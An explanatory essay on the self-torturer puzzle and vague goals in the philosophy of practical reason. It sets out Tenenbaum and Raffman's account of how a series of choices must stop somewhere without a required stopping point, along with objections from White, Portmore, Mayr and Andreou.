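# Vague goals and arbitrary stopping points: when a series of choices must end somewhere but nowhere in particular

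## What is the problem of knowing when to stop?

A person reading in bed wants to know how the chapter ends and also wants a good night's sleep. One more page takes about thirty seconds, which is too little to turn a rested morning into a tired one. The same is true of each page after that, even at two in the morning, but a reader who keeps going for that reason gets no sleep at all. Philosophers of practical reason, who study how people should decide what to do, are interested in such cases because each step looks sensible while the whole course of action plainly does not.

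White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, discusses the late-night reader alongside a smoker tempted by one more cigarette and his own temptation to stop at a doughnut shop on the way to the train. He reasons that a doughnut today would give him pleasure and barely affect his weight, health or bank balance, however many doughnuts he has eaten before or will eat later. When he walks past, it is usually because he notices that the same reasoning will apply tomorrow, and that a doughnut on every trip would do him more harm than the doughnuts are worth. But today's doughnut still has an upside and no significant downside, so it is not obvious why a fact about all the doughnuts should count against this one.

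The pattern can arise without self-indulgence. Portmore (2018), in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, imagines an official deciding how many citizens to order to cut their carbon emissions. Whatever number she considers, she would rather exempt one more person, but she would also rather give the order to everyone than to no one.

People pursue goals such as sleep, health and a tolerable climate through many small steps, with no definite step at which they achieve or lose the goal. Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, call such a goal a "vague project" and think most human projects are like this. "Vague goal" is a plainer name for the same thing.

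### Quinn's self-torturer

In real cases, the smoker may be addicted, the reader may have misjudged the hour, and most people can make up for a short night later in the week. The philosopher Warren Quinn invented a case without these complications in *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990). A man, whom Quinn calls the self-torturer, wears a medical device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. The current increases so little from one setting to the next that he cannot feel the difference.

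At the start of each week he may freely try out and compare settings, after which the dial goes back to where it stood. He can then leave it there or advance it by one setting and collect $10,000. Once he has taken the money for a step, he may never turn the dial back. If he advances it every week, he will reach the last setting in a little over nineteen years and will have collected $10,000,000.

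Settings that are far apart do feel different. If he keeps going, he will reach settings so painful that he would gladly give back the entire fortune to return to 0, but by then he cannot. A reader may doubt that steps too small to feel could add up to so much. White replies that the device never comes off, so for a man with most of his life ahead of him, constant pain can ruin the rest of it without ever being especially intense.

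The conditions rule out some easy explanations. The self-torturer knows what a higher setting feels like because of the weekly trial. He isn't weak-willed either, since one of Quinn's assumptions, as Portmore lists them, is that he can always advance one setting and then stop there for good. If he reaches 1,000, he has taken a thousand steps, each of which he could have refused.

The puzzle also arises if each increase in pain is barely noticeable rather than strictly impossible to feel. As Tenenbaum and Raffman point out, it seems just as reasonable to accept a slight, barely noticeable increase in pain for a large sum of money, and just as reasonable to prefer poverty to lasting agony. Those two attitudes are enough to create the puzzle, and nearly everyone has them. Quinn likewise writes, in the text reprinted as *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1994), that "most of us are like him in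 one way or another," and gives the example of people who like to eat but also care about how they look.

### How ordinary preferences come to run in a loop

To prefer one option to another, here, is to rank it higher after taking into account everything one cares about. The self-torturer cares about two things, money and freedom from pain. He prefers stopping at setting 1 to staying at 0 because the two feel the same and at 1 he has $10,000 instead of nothing. He prefers 2 to 1 for the same reason, and 3 to 2. At 300 he has $3,000,000 and perhaps a dull ache, and he prefers 301, where the ache feels no worse and he has $3,010,000. At every setting up to 999, he prefers the next one.

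On the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), preferences are transitive if anyone who prefers x to y, and y to z, also prefers x to z. Suppose the self-torturer's preferences were transitive. He prefers 2 to 1 and 1 to 0, so he would prefer 2 to 0. He prefers 3 to 2, so he would prefer 3 to 0, and then 4 to 0, and by the same reasoning 1,000 to 0. But he does not prefer 1,000 to 0. He would pay ten million dollars to get from the one to the other. His preferences therefore run in a circle, with "<" meaning "less preferred than":

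0 < 1 < 2 < … < 999 < 1,000 < 0

Philosophers call such preferences cyclic, and they are hard to reconcile with the standard theory of rational choice. That theory assigns each outcome a number, called its utility, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. When the outcome of an option is uncertain, its expected utility is found by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. For example, a one-in-ten chance of an outcome with a utility of 50, and otherwise nothing, has an expected utility of 5. The theory holds that a rational person chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

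It is easy to assign numbers to any one pair of neighbouring settings, since 301 just gets a higher number than 300. But no set of numbers can fit all these pairs and also the self-torturer's horror of the last setting. If u(0) < u(1), u(1) < u(2), and so on up the dial, then u(0) < u(1,000), yet he prefers 0 to 1,000, which requires u(0) > u(1,000).

Many theorists conclude only that the self-torturer is irrational. Their best-known argument is the money pump. Someone who prefers computer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and who will pay a dollar for each trade up, can begin with computer C and $100, make three trades he is glad to make, and finish with computer C and $97. The self-torturer could do the same if someone let him buy his way back. At setting 1,000 he would pay over his ten million, return to 0, and be ready to start again. Tenenbaum and Raffman agree that a person who did this would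 not be rational, but they find the verdict unsatisfying. Each preference in the loop looks like one a sensible person would have, and calling the person irrational does not explain what is wrong with any of them or help him decide where to stop turning the dial.

Suppose he follows the most natural rule, which is to take the better of his two options each week. The rule moves him from 0 to 1, then from 1 to 2, and never gives him a reason to stop, because the comparison is the same every week. By 600, say, he is in serious pain and wishes he had never begun. He now prefers 0 to 600, but he can't go back to 0. He can only choose between 600 and 601, which feel alike, and he is paid for moving to 601. He ends up at the last setting by choosing what he prefers each week, though he would never pick it if he could choose once among all 1,001 settings.

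Looking ahead does not obviously help. Portmore considers a man who knows he will always do what he ought to do. If he ought to advance whenever the next setting is better, he can predict at the outset that he will go on to 1,000. He prefers staying at 0 to that, so it appears that he ought not to take even the first step. But the first step would earn him $10,000 and make no difference he can feel, and he is able to take it and then stop. He therefore seems both obliged to advance to 1 and obliged not to. Portmore takes this as a sign that both lines of reasoning go wrong somewhere. This seems right, since one leads him to 1,000 and the other keeps him at 0, when the sensible choice is to stop somewhere in between.

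### Vagueness and the heap

The friend would have trouble naming the place. The self-torturer is clearly better off at setting 10, with $100,000 and negligible discomfort, than he was at 0, and clearly worse off at 1,000. Quinn held that nobody could find the first setting at which the man would rather be back at 0. Nor could anybody find the first setting at which the comparison with 0 becomes unclear. Philosophers call this vagueness. A vague word or goal has clear cases on either side and borderline cases between them, with no sharp line where the borderline cases begin or end. "Tall" is vague, and so is "in tolerable pain".

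Vagueness gives rise to the ancient sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. The paradox starts from two claims that seem true. Ten thousand grains of sand make a heap, and taking one grain away from a heap always leaves a heap. Applying the second claim 9,999 times leads to the false conclusion that a single grain is a heap. The self-torturer can argue in the same way that one step never turns an acceptable life into an unacceptable one, so if life at 300 is acceptable, life at 1,000 must be too.

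The self-torturer's problem only partly resembles the sorites. Someone considering the sorites can reject the conclusion without deciding which premise is at fault, but the self-torturer must decide every week whether to turn up the dial, and he can't turn it back down. He also has a positive reason to take each step, whereas no one gains anything by calling the smaller pile a heap.

### Three questions about stopping

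Almost everyone agrees roughly that the self-torturer should advance for a while, make a good deal of money, and stop before the pain gets too bad. White observes that this rough agreement leaves three questions open, and that answering one may not answer the others.

One practical question is what principle or strategy could help the man choose a stopping point, or at least keep him from ending up in agony. Suppose, for example, that any setting from about 200 to about 400 would serve both his goals well enough, giving him between two and four million dollars and a discomfort he could live with. The range has no sharp edges, so 195 may be fine too. White mentions that the best advice available may be to pick a setting within some such range more or less at random.

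The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser called this kind of selection "picking" and reserved "choosing" for cases where a difference in preference settles which option to take. In *Opting*, Ullmann-Margalit gives the example of a guest who takes one candy from a bowl of identical candies. The guest wants a candy but has no reason to want that one over any other. She adds that picking need not be trivial, because it is defined by the balance of reasons and the stakes may be high. Sunstein, in *Picking vs. Choosing*, says one advantage of picking is that it is easier than choosing, and he thinks that even government officials sometimes do well to pick.

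The candies in the bowl are all equally good, whereas the self-torturer prefers each setting of the dial to the one below it. He prefers 301 to 300, for example. But he still picks where to stop, in the sense that he has no reason to favour 300 over all the other stopping points in the range. Comparing each one with the next setting up can't single any of them out, because the next setting is better by the same $10,000 every time.

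White's other two questions are theoretical. Why is it irrational to go all the way to 1,000? It clearly seems irrational, but a critic should be able to identify the mistake, and there was a good argument for every step. Tenenbaum and Raffman make the question harder by imagining an amnesiac self-torturer. He faces the same thousand offers, but each week he has forgotten the earlier ones, attributes his pain to an accidental injury and has no reason to expect further offers. He too ends up in agony, but he never seems to have been irrational. Both men faced the same money and pain at every step, so the original self-torturer's irrationality must have something to do with his knowing that the choices form a series. It is far from clear how that knowledge could matter, since he also knew that he could decline every later offer.

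The remaining question is why it is not irrational to stop earlier. A man who stops at 300 turns down $10,000 to avoid a change he can't feel. If he were offered that trade only once, and not as part of a series, it would be reasonable to accept it and perhaps foolish to refuse. A philosopher could convincingly explain why the man at 1,000 has failed without explaining why it is sensible for the man at 300 to refuse, or why he should stop tonight rather than next week.

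Quinn's answer was that the self-torturer should make a reasonable plan at the start about where to stop, and then keep to it. Quinn thinks such a plan still binds him when the moment comes if he correctly foresaw all the facts when he made it, including what he would later prefer. Other philosophers dispute whether plans bind in this way, and White objects that the answer does not cover a man who never made one.

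But suppose he does make one, and picks 300, though he had no better reason to pick it than 301. When he gets there, he feels exactly as he expected to feel, and he is offered another $10,000 to go up to the next setting, which would have been just as good a place to stop. Can he be rationally required to stop somewhere if he is not required to stop at any particular setting? And if he knows that the point he picked is arbitrary, can he stick to it when he is offered one more step?

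## How can a vague goal require stopping without requiring any particular stopping point?

According to Tenenbaum and Raffman, the self-torturer must stop somewhere, although there is no particular setting at which he must stop. They derive this from the principle of instrumental reasoning, which few philosophers reject. On this principle, a rational person who has a goal takes the steps she believes necessary to reach it. Someone who wants to catch the nine o'clock train, and knows that the walk to the station takes half an hour, leaves by half past eight. The principle is easy to apply here because there is a definite moment after which she will miss the train. Tenenbaum and Raffman ask what the principle requires when a goal has no such moment.

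### Goals that take many small actions

Their main example is a person writing a book. It is vague how good the book has to be and vague how long she may take over it. Tenenbaum and Raffman think five things are true of her:

- She can finish the book only by performing many small actions, such as typing a paragraph or checking a source.
- She could have skipped any one of these actions and still have finished.
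- On many of the occasions when she works, she would prefer to be doing something else, because one session is so unlikely to affect whether she finishes.
- If she had done the other thing every time she preferred it, she would not have written the book.
- She would rather work at every opportunity than not write the book at all.

They admit that the last claim is stronger than they need, since a life spent writing at every possible moment might be very unpleasant. It is enough for the claim to hold for many of the writer's opportunities to work. The self-torturer's situation is much the same with acting and refraining reversed, since he fails by never getting round to refusing, as the writer does by never getting round to working.

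Suppose the writer is reading the newspaper on her porch one Sunday afternoon. She considers reading one more article but goes back to work instead, not expecting to enjoy it, only because she wants to finish writing her book. After finishing it, she realises that she could have read the article and still finished. Tenenbaum and Raffman think she need not regret going back to work, and this seems right. She could have skipped any one session and still finished, so if that made working a mistake, every session was a mistake, and she had to make hundreds of mistakes to write a good book.

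Vagueness alone does not create this situation. Tenenbaum and Raffman imagine someone who wants to give free hair-growth products to all bald people and nobody else. "Bald" is as vague as "heap", but this person could conceivably carry out the whole project by pressing one button. The writer cannot finish her project in a single act, because her success depends on how she spends her time over months or years, and nobody can measure how much a particular hour contributed.

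### Means that are neither necessary nor sufficient

Philosophers usually count an action as a means to a goal if it is necessary or sufficient for reaching that goal. An hour of typing is neither. Tenenbaum and Raffman compare such actions to the atoms in a car engine. The car needs its engine, which consists of atoms, but it would run just as well if any one atom were missing. They call this kind of action a general means. A person must perform it often enough to reach the goal, but no single instance is necessary.

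This is different from having several equally good ways to do something. Suppose a man wants to buy milk on his way home and will pass seven grocery stores that sell it. When he sets out, he doesn't need to stop at any particular one. But if he walks past the first six, he must stop at the seventh, because one purchase achieves his goal and this is his last chance to make it. The writer never faces a last chance like this. If she does too little, she will have no book or a bad one, but there is no moment when, given what she has done so far, writing at that moment determines whether she ends up with a good book.

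Tenenbaum and Raffman say that a goal is "generally implicated" in a choice when one of the options is a general means to it. They give four conditions for this:

1. While the person is pursuing the goal, she will have several opportunities to perform an action of the relevant kind.
2. If she never performed one, she would not achieve the goal.
3. No particular performance is necessary or sufficient for the goal, or an indispensable part of some set of actions that would be sufficient. (It is enough if she could not know of any performance that it was.)
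4. She knows that the other three conditions hold.

Refusing to advance the dial meets all four. The self-torturer can refuse in any week, and if he never does, he will end up at 1,000. Suppose he is at 300 and has forty years to live. He will have about two thousand more opportunities to advance. He could take any one of them, or even fifty, and still have a tolerable life, so he doesn't need to refuse on any particular occasion. One refusal isn't enough either, because he can advance the following week. He also knows all this.

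The fourth condition explains why the amnesiac self-torturer seems rational when the original one does not. A person can refuse offers as a means to a life without much pain only if he knows that he faces a series of them. The amnesiac doesn't know this, so as far as he can tell, refusing an offer would cost him $10,000 and protect nothing.

### A requirement on the whole, and permissions along the way

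Tenenbaum and Raffman distinguish two perspectives on what the writer does. From the extended perspective, we look at everything she does between starting and finishing, and ask whether it adds up to an acceptable book without interfering too much with her other goals. This requires her to do enough work, but a great many schedules would meet that requirement. She might have written a slightly better book if she had read fewer newspapers, but that doesn't show that she did too little.

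From the punctate perspective, one looks at the options she has at a single moment and what each would contribute by itself. This usually gives her only permissions about the book, not requirements. At four o'clock on Sunday, she may keep reading, as she would prefer, or go back to work.

The permissions follow from the requirement, because if the writer always had to do what she most preferred at the moment, she could never do enough work, and so could not rationally pursue the goal. Tenenbaum (2023), in *Precis of rational powers in action*, argues that a theory of rationality should demand neither more nor less than the goal needs. He imagines listening to the radio in the middle of baking a cake. At every moment he would rather listen for another millisecond, and one more millisecond never spoils the cake. If he had to keep listening for as long as he preferred to, he would never bake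 the cake. If he had to switch off at one exact moment, that would be more than his goal needs, since he could go back to baking a millisecond later and do just as well. So he must be permitted to stop listening before he wants to, and he must do so at some point.

These permissions differ from a more familiar kind in ethics, the permission to do less than the best. Some moral philosophers hold that a person often need not bring about the best outcome, for example when doing so would require too great a sacrifice from her. The writer who puts down her newspaper is not settling for less. Tenenbaum and Raffman argue that nobody can get certain good things, such as a finished book, by always doing what would be best at the moment.

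Knowing which overall results she prefers would not help the writer either. She may think it better to write the book and regularly visit her aunt in a nursing home than to write it and neglect her aunt, and better to write the book and run a good marathon than to write it and barely finish the race. But on a given afternoon, writing, going for a run and phoning her aunt would each fit these rankings. If she ends up with the book, the visits and the marathon, and not by accident, Tenenbaum and Raffman see nothing else that rationality could require of her. If she keeps reading the newspaper until it is too late to write anything, she has been irrational over the whole period, though perhaps not at any moment in it. They call this top-down irrationality.

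### What this means for the dial

The self-torturer has two vague goals: to live a life fairly free of pain and to make enough money. If he had only the first, he could refuse every offer. But he makes nothing if he never advances, so the second goal rules out stopping for good very early. He could still skip a week at setting 50, provided he carried on later. Together, the two goals leave him an acceptable range of stopping points, roughly 200 to 400 in the running example. The table applies that range to several places where he might stop for good.

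| Final setting | Money | Enough money? | Fairly free of pain? | Acceptable overall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $200,000 | No | Yes | No |
| 190 | $1,900,000 | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| 300 | $3,000,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 410 | $4,100,000 | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| 700 | $7,000,000 | Yes | No | No |

What he must do, then, is stop at 200, or at 201, or at 202, and so on up to about 400. Let O mean "it is required that" and let S300 mean "he stops for good at setting 300", and likewise for the other settings. Then this is true:

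O(S200 or S201 or S202 or … or S400)

But O(S200) is false, and so is the same claim about every other setting in the range. There is no contradiction here, because a requirement to do one of several things does not imply a requirement to do any particular one of them. For example, a jury may have to elect one of its members as foreperson without having to elect any particular juror.

This answers the worry that a stopping point cannot be both arbitrary and required. The self-torturer must stop somewhere in the range because both his goals depend on it, so that requirement is not arbitrary. His choice of 300 is arbitrary, and he didn't have to stop there. If he plans to stop at 300 but stops at 301 instead, he meets the requirement equally well.

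Tenenbaum and Raffman doubt that the self-torturer needs a method for finding the moment to stop, and they do not offer one. They compare him to someone who takes a break from an important memo to browse the web. One more second of browsing would never prevent her from finishing the memo, yet people in her position often go back to work in time without tossing a coin or using any other device to choose the moment. Some psychological mechanism presumably explains why she stops at a particular second, but it does not justify stopping then instead of a second later.

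### Does the requirement tighten near the upper edge?

The dial and the grocery stores have the same logical form. The man who wants milk must stop at one of the stores, but at the outset there is no particular store at which he must stop. The difference appears only when he has passed six of them, because then only one is left and he must stop there. The self-torturer would be in the same position on reaching 400 if his range of acceptable stopping points ended exactly there.

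But the range has no exact end. If he could live with the pain at 400, he could live with it at 401, which feels the same. The requirement to stop does tighten as he climbs, in that he has fewer steps left in which to meet it. Suppose everyone agrees that 450 is too far. A man at 250 has plenty of time to stop, a man at 350 has fewer than a hundred steps left, and a man at 430 has fewer than twenty.

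The requirement to stop does not narrow to a single step, such as 449. That would require a setting where he could still stop without clearly having gone too far, followed by one where he clearly had. But if 450 is clearly too far, 449 is either clearly too far as well or so close to it that he has little left to save by stopping there. Tenenbaum allows for such borderline cases in a blog post, *Rational Powers in Action III*, noting that it may sometimes be undetermined or unknowable whether a person stopped at an acceptable point. He also qualifies the claim that there is no last moment for stopping, adding that there may be one, but that if so, the person has no way of knowing it.

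The account also runs into trouble well past the upper edge. Tenenbaum and Raffman hold that a goal gives no permission once a person can no longer pursue it. If someone on his deathbed has written only a few pages of his book, the book gives him no reason to spend his last hours typing. Suppose a self-torturer has foolishly gone on to 600. He can't turn the dial back, so a life fairly free of pain is out of his reach. It seems to follow that this goal no longer permits him to refuse more money, and that he should keep taking it. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, points out that nobody would say this about a man who had gone too far, since going on would only make things worse.

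The natural repair is to say that the man has more than one goal about pain. He wanted a life fairly free of it, and now that he has lost that, he still wants to avoid agony. This second goal is also vague, so it permits him to refuse at 600 and requires him to stop somewhere before the pain becomes agonising. Tenenbaum and Raffman use "project" broadly enough to allow this. But the repair makes it harder to say how many goals he has, and a critic may suspect that he simply wants less pain at every setting.

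### Barry and the single injection

Tenenbaum and Raffman expect any solution to the puzzle to meet a condition they call Non-Segmentation. Under this condition, the self-torturer must stop before the last setting when he faces the whole series, but he may, and perhaps must, take any single step when he faces it in isolation.

Their example is a man called Barry, who has developed chronic back pain. It hurts as much as the device would at a setting where a self-torturer might have stopped, say 400. Researchers studying how the body absorbs vitamin A want to give him one injection of a drug, and they offer to pay him as much as a self-torturer gets for one step on the dial. Barry has no vitamin deficiency and is in no danger of an overdose. The injection will make his back slightly worse, but too slightly for him to notice. Enough injections would leave him in so much pain that he would gladly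 return all the money, but the researchers want to give him only one, and he can trust them.

It seems clear that Barry may take the money, even if a self-torturer in the same pain would do well to stop. Tenenbaum and Raffman can explain the difference because Barry, unlike the self-torturer, does not face a series of injections. He will get either no further offers or so few that he could accept them all without ruining his life. Refusing this one is therefore not a general means to a life fairly free of pain, and that goal does not give him permission to refuse. They conclude that he must accept. If scientists all over his university were running similar experiments, he would face a series and could reasonably refuse.

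The standard theory of rational choice cannot distinguish the two cases in this way, because it treats a choice the same whether it stands alone or forms part of a series, as long as the outcomes are the same. In *Rational Powers in Action III*, Tenenbaum uses this to argue against the theory. The theory implies that there is a last setting at which the self-torturer may stop. Suppose someone's back already hurts as much as the device would at that setting, and he could use the money to renovate his kitchen. A study of a cosmetic product offers him the usual payment, and taking part will raise his pain by one undetectable step. If it would be irrational for the self-torturer to take that step on the dial, the theory implies that it is also irrational for this man to join the study, assuming his wealth and preferences are the same. Tenenbaum finds this very hard to believe.

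The argument is strong, but it depends heavily on Non-Segmentation. White accepts the condition on the ground that anyone who denies it is denying that there is a puzzle. A defender of the standard theory might willingly deny that. Elson, for instance, thinks that some step on the dial is the last one worth taking, though it is vague which. On this view, there should also be a level of back pain at which Barry ought to turn the money down. Most people would find it strange to tell him so, but that may be partly because nobody could tell him which level it was.

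### Did Tenenbaum and Raffman add a goal?

Quinn described a man with certain preferences about money and pain, but did not say that the man had a project of living a life fairly free of pain. One could therefore object that Tenenbaum and Raffman solve the puzzle by adding something to it. The objection is stronger because they themselves say that a solution should not give the man any new preferences.

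Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that preferences that run in a loop are not puzzling on their own. If someone announced that he prefers Monday to Tuesday, Tuesday to Wednesday, and Wednesday to Monday, philosophers would feel little need to explain how this could be reasonable. The self-torturer is puzzling because his preferences do look reasonable, and they look reasonable because most people would not give up a life fairly free of pain for any amount of money. Tenenbaum and Raffman think that anyone with this attitude already has the goal. They challenge the critic to describe a self-torturer whose preferences still seem sensible but who has no such goal or anything similar to it, which they don't think can be done.

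This reply works well against the charge that the goal is an addition, but less well against the objection that the goal has been misdescribed. A 2016 blog post, *Do we have Vague Projects?*, makes that objection. It argues that an interest in avoiding pain is graded, not vague, because less pain is better than more and there is no blurred level at which a person has avoided enough. The post takes a similar view of books and describes aiming at some vague level of sufficiency as strange.

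A goal can have both a vague minimum and better and worse ways of meeting it. Many people with a bad knee would say that they want to be comfortable enough to get on with their lives, and they would also be glad of any further improvement. Tenenbaum allows for such goals. Someone building a house achieves his goal if the house is acceptable, and a house of straw might be acceptable, but if none of his other goals are at stake he should still choose bricks. The real disagreement is about the minimum. Tenenbaum and Raffman need there to be a vague level of pain beyond which money no longer makes up for it in the way it did before. Someone who would always accept a little more pain for a little more money, at some suitable rate, has no such level, so their account does not apply to him.

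### When may he refuse?

White thinks the account is incomplete even if the self-torturer does have a vague goal, because choosing a general means is sometimes absurd. Suppose a philosopher is writing an article in her office when she learns that a nearby nuclear power plant is leaking radiation. The authorities advise everyone to leave the area for a few weeks. If she stays, she may still live reasonably long, but she can expect a considerably shorter life. Leaving won't hurt the article, because the deadline is far away and she can easily write at home. Typing in her office is a general means to finishing the article, but it would be ridiculous for her to stay and do it.

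Tenenbaum and Raffman agree that the permission has limits. A writer may not type a few more pages when she could be saving someone she loves from a burning building or should be at a dialysis appointment. White objects that they say little about where the limits are. He suggests a modest principle that would cover the radiation case: a person should take an option that would substantially improve her success in an important goal if neither taking nor passing up the alternative would make an appreciable difference to any goal. On this principle, the philosopher should leave, which is sensible. But it also seems to follow that the self-torturer should advance, since the $10,000 is a substantial gain and one refusal makes no appreciable difference to his pain. The same reasoning would apply every week until he reached 1,000.

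Tenenbaum and Raffman could reply that the principle does not apply to a man who already has $3,000,000. His goal is to make enough money, and another $10,000 would increase his fortune by a third of one per cent, which hardly affects whether he has enough. The philosopher, by contrast, would lose a good part of her life by staying. Perhaps, then, a person may choose a general means when doing so does very little harm to her other goals.

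This is probably part of the truth, but it doesn't fully answer White. The puzzle remains even if the payments don't become trivial as the man gets richer. Tenenbaum and Raffman themselves suggest increasing the payments if money starts to lose its value for him. Suppose each new payment doubled his fortune. He would then give up a great deal each time he refused, and by White's principle he should go on, yet he would still have to stop before the pain ruined his life. The account implies that he may refuse in this case too, but it doesn't explain why he may refuse when the philosopher may not stay in her office.

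### When two goals conflict

Tenenbaum and Raffman consider the objection that talk of an acceptable range skips over the hardest part of the self-torturer's problem, which is deciding how much pain to accept for how much money. They agree that how much money is enough for him depends partly on how much it hurts to get it. But they deny that he could assign a weight to each goal and calculate the best compromise, because there is no best compromise when both goals are vague.

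Tenenbaum and Raffman describe a man called Harry, who wants to make as much money as possible and to live completely without pain. Once Harry learns about the dial, he should see that he cannot do both. Under the principle of instrumental reasoning, he may not pursue two goals he knows he can't achieve together, so he must revise at least one. The principle does not determine which one, or how, and Tenenbaum and Raffman accept that there may be no procedure for working this out.

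In a more cheerful example from Tenenbaum, a woman who has devoted her life to singing discovers the joys of running marathons. She tries to do both at once, but her singing suffers when she is out of breath, and her training suffers when she stops to hit a note. She could give up one of them, sing a lot and be a decent runner, or train seriously and sing from time to time. Instrumental reason requires her to make some such change, but no particular one. Some would say the strength of her desires should settle the matter. Tenenbaum thinks this is a claim about what is worth pursuing, not about how to pursue goals efficiently, and that it soon turns into a form of hedonism.

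The acceptable range on the dial therefore depends on how the self-torturer has already adjusted his goals. If he has settled for a few million dollars and some discomfort, his range is from 200 to 400. Another man might care more about comfort and have a range from 50 to 150, and neither would be making a mistake in instrumental reasoning. This seems reasonable, since a theory of how to pursue goals need not specify which goals to have.

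It still leaves a loophole. Suppose whenever the self-torturer nears the top of his range, he decides he can put up with a little more pain than he used to think. If he keeps lowering his standard, he can reach 1,000 without ever failing to take the means to a goal he still has. Tenenbaum discusses a similar case in which a coward sets out to find the Holy Grail, hears that a terrifying rabbit is guarding the way, and decides she never much wanted the Grail. She has not violated the principle of instrumental reasoning, because she no longer has the goal. Tenenbaum still thinks she is not fully rational, because her cowardice limits her ability to pursue whatever goals she might set herself. One could criticise the self-torturer in the same way if he gives up his standard of comfort whenever someone offers him another $10,000.

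## Can a series of choices be irrational when no single choice in it is?

Suppose a self-torturer wants a life fairly free of pain, by the same standard of comfort from the first week to the last. He knows exactly how the dial works, yet he still ends up at 1,000. He has plainly been irrational, but he would struggle to say in which week he made his mistake. When he went from 300 to 301, he took $10,000 for a change he couldn't feel, and he could say the same about every other step.

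Tenenbaum thinks there may be no such week. The man's irrationality would then be top-down, like that of the writer who keeps reading the newspaper until it is too late. In *Rational Powers in Action* (2020), Tenenbaum calls the underlying claim "non-supervenience". One set of facts supervenes on another if the first cannot differ unless the second differs too. The beauty of a painting probably supervenes on the arrangement of its paint, since two canvases with the same paint in the same places must be equally beautiful. Tenenbaum denies that the rationality of a period supervenes on the rationality of its moments. On his view, two people could both be rational at every moment of the same ten years, even though only one of them was rational over the ten years as a whole.

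### The argument for non-supervenience

The claim is part of Tenenbaum's Extended Theory of Rationality. Most current theories start from a person's mental states at a moment, such as preferences, and evaluate choices by whether those states support them. Tenenbaum starts from actions that take time. If a woman is baking a cake, for example, she is rational to make the batter because that is a means to baking the cake. She is still baking during gaps, such as a minute spent listening to the radio, and it would be irrational to fill a gap with something that ruined the cake. If a friend asks for help moving house, she says she can't come because she is baking a cake.

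Applied to the dial, the argument for non-supervenience runs as follows:

1. A life fairly free of pain has no exact limit, so there is no setting at which stopping would save the goal and one more step would ruin it.
2. A theory of how to pursue goals should demand only what those goals need. This goal does not need the man to stop at one exact setting, since he would do just as well to stop a step later.
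3. So at each setting he may take the next step.
4. If he takes every step, he fails to achieve a goal that he had all along and could have achieved.
5. Someone who knowingly fails in this way is irrational, because he has not taken sufficient means to his goal.
6. So he is irrational over the whole series, although he was not irrational at any one setting.

Another man stops at 300. Each week, both men did only what they were free to do, but only the man at 1,000 was irrational over the years. If that is right, the verdicts on each week's choice do not determine the verdict on the whole series. Similarly, a son who never phones his mother neglects her, even if there was nothing wrong with not phoning on any particular day.

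The third step is the most doubtful. Even if there is no setting at which the man clearly has to stop, it doesn't follow that he is clearly allowed to go on at every setting. In the sorites, nobody can point to the grain whose removal destroys the heap, but few people conclude that removing a grain never matters. Perhaps at some settings it is indeterminate whether he may go on. And if there is a last moment to stop but nobody can know when it is, as Tenenbaum allows, then the man made a mistake in a particular week, though nobody could say which.

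Tenenbaum has a partial reply to this. He wants a theory of rationality to supply principles that guide people's choices, not just evaluate them, and a requirement to stop at an unknowable setting could not guide anyone. This explains why the theory should not require the self-torturer to stop at a particular setting, but it does not quite show that every step he took was rational.

### What the self-torturer knows and the amnesiac does not

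The amnesiac self-torturer takes the same thousand steps, but he seems rational to the end. On Tenenbaum and Raffman's account, he can't refuse an offer as a means to a life fairly free of pain, because he doesn't know the offer is part of a series. He ends up in agony without neglecting any means he knew he had, whereas the original self-torturer neglected one for nineteen years.

This comparison shows that the money and pain at each step don't determine whether a man is rational. It is weaker evidence for non-supervenience, because what a person knows is also a fact about a particular moment. A critic can agree that only the original self-torturer was irrational, but say he was irrational in certain weeks because of what he knew then. The amnesiac lacked that knowledge and made no mistake in any week.

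### Can "often enough" guide anyone?

In a 2023 symposium on Tenenbaum's book in *Philosophical Inquiries*, the philosopher Erasmus Mayr raises an objection. He wants to read *War and Peace* on a beach holiday, but at any given moment he would rather do something else. Under Tenenbaum's theory, he should read often enough to finish, but he doesn't have to read at any particular moment. Mayr asks how the theory can help someone decide between reading another chapter and going for a swim.

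Tenenbaum replies that if both options are permissible, no principle of rationality determines which to choose, just as none determines which of two permissible films to watch. On his view, the only guidance is "Do it enough times." He finds this easier to accept over a short period, as when a first-time skydiver needs a little time to collect herself at the open door of the plane. If she takes too long, the crew will close the door and turn back. She has to jump soon enough, but it would be silly to look for the exact moment when she must bend her legs.

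Portmore complains that Tenenbaum and Raffman describe which series of actions are permissible without saying whether the self-torturer may advance in a given week. As in the reply to Mayr, the answer is that in most weeks he may either advance or refuse. This is unsatisfying only if one expects rationality to require a particular option in every choice.

Tenenbaum does offer more help to people who expect to fail. If Mayr knows that he will keep putting the book down, he should treat this as a fact about his circumstances, like a forecast of rain, and adopt a stricter policy, such as ten pages before breakfast. Tenenbaum admits that this reasoning can be a kind of cheating. Someone who gives up on skydiving because she predicts that she will be too scared to jump is treating her own cowardice as something outside her control.

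Mayr and Tenenbaum also disagree about a writer who wastes a long time, then works faster and finishes a good book by the deadline. Mayr thinks she was irrational while she was procrastinating. Tenenbaum thinks that, as far as the book is concerned, she was never irrational, since she finished it through her own competent work and not by luck. She may have failed in smaller aims, for example by staying at home to write ten pages and then not writing them. So while she is wasting a Monday, it may not yet be settled whether that Monday belongs to an irrational period, since that depends largely on what she does later.

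### Andreou on what a person is in the middle of doing

Andreou (2023), in *Instrumental rationality and proceeding acceptably over time*, agrees with Tenenbaum that goals can be vague and that a theory of rationality has to cover extended actions. But she suspects that a person who acts irrationally over a period also acts irrationally at some moment in it. She distinguishes what a person completes in a moment from what the person is doing at that moment. A woman who has just turned on the oven is making a cake, even if she accidentally burns down the kitchen soon afterwards and never finishes the cake.

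Similarly, a writer who reads one more web page completes a harmless act, but while she reads she may also be frittering away her life. If that is incompatible with her goal of writing a book, Andreou thinks she may be irrational while she reads, even though reading a page isn't irrational in itself. She need not want to fritter away her life or be happy about it. Andreou holds her accountable for it, just as people are accountable for failing to do what their goals require. Andreou also thinks a woman might be frittering away her life this year even if a near-death experience next year leads her to great achievements.

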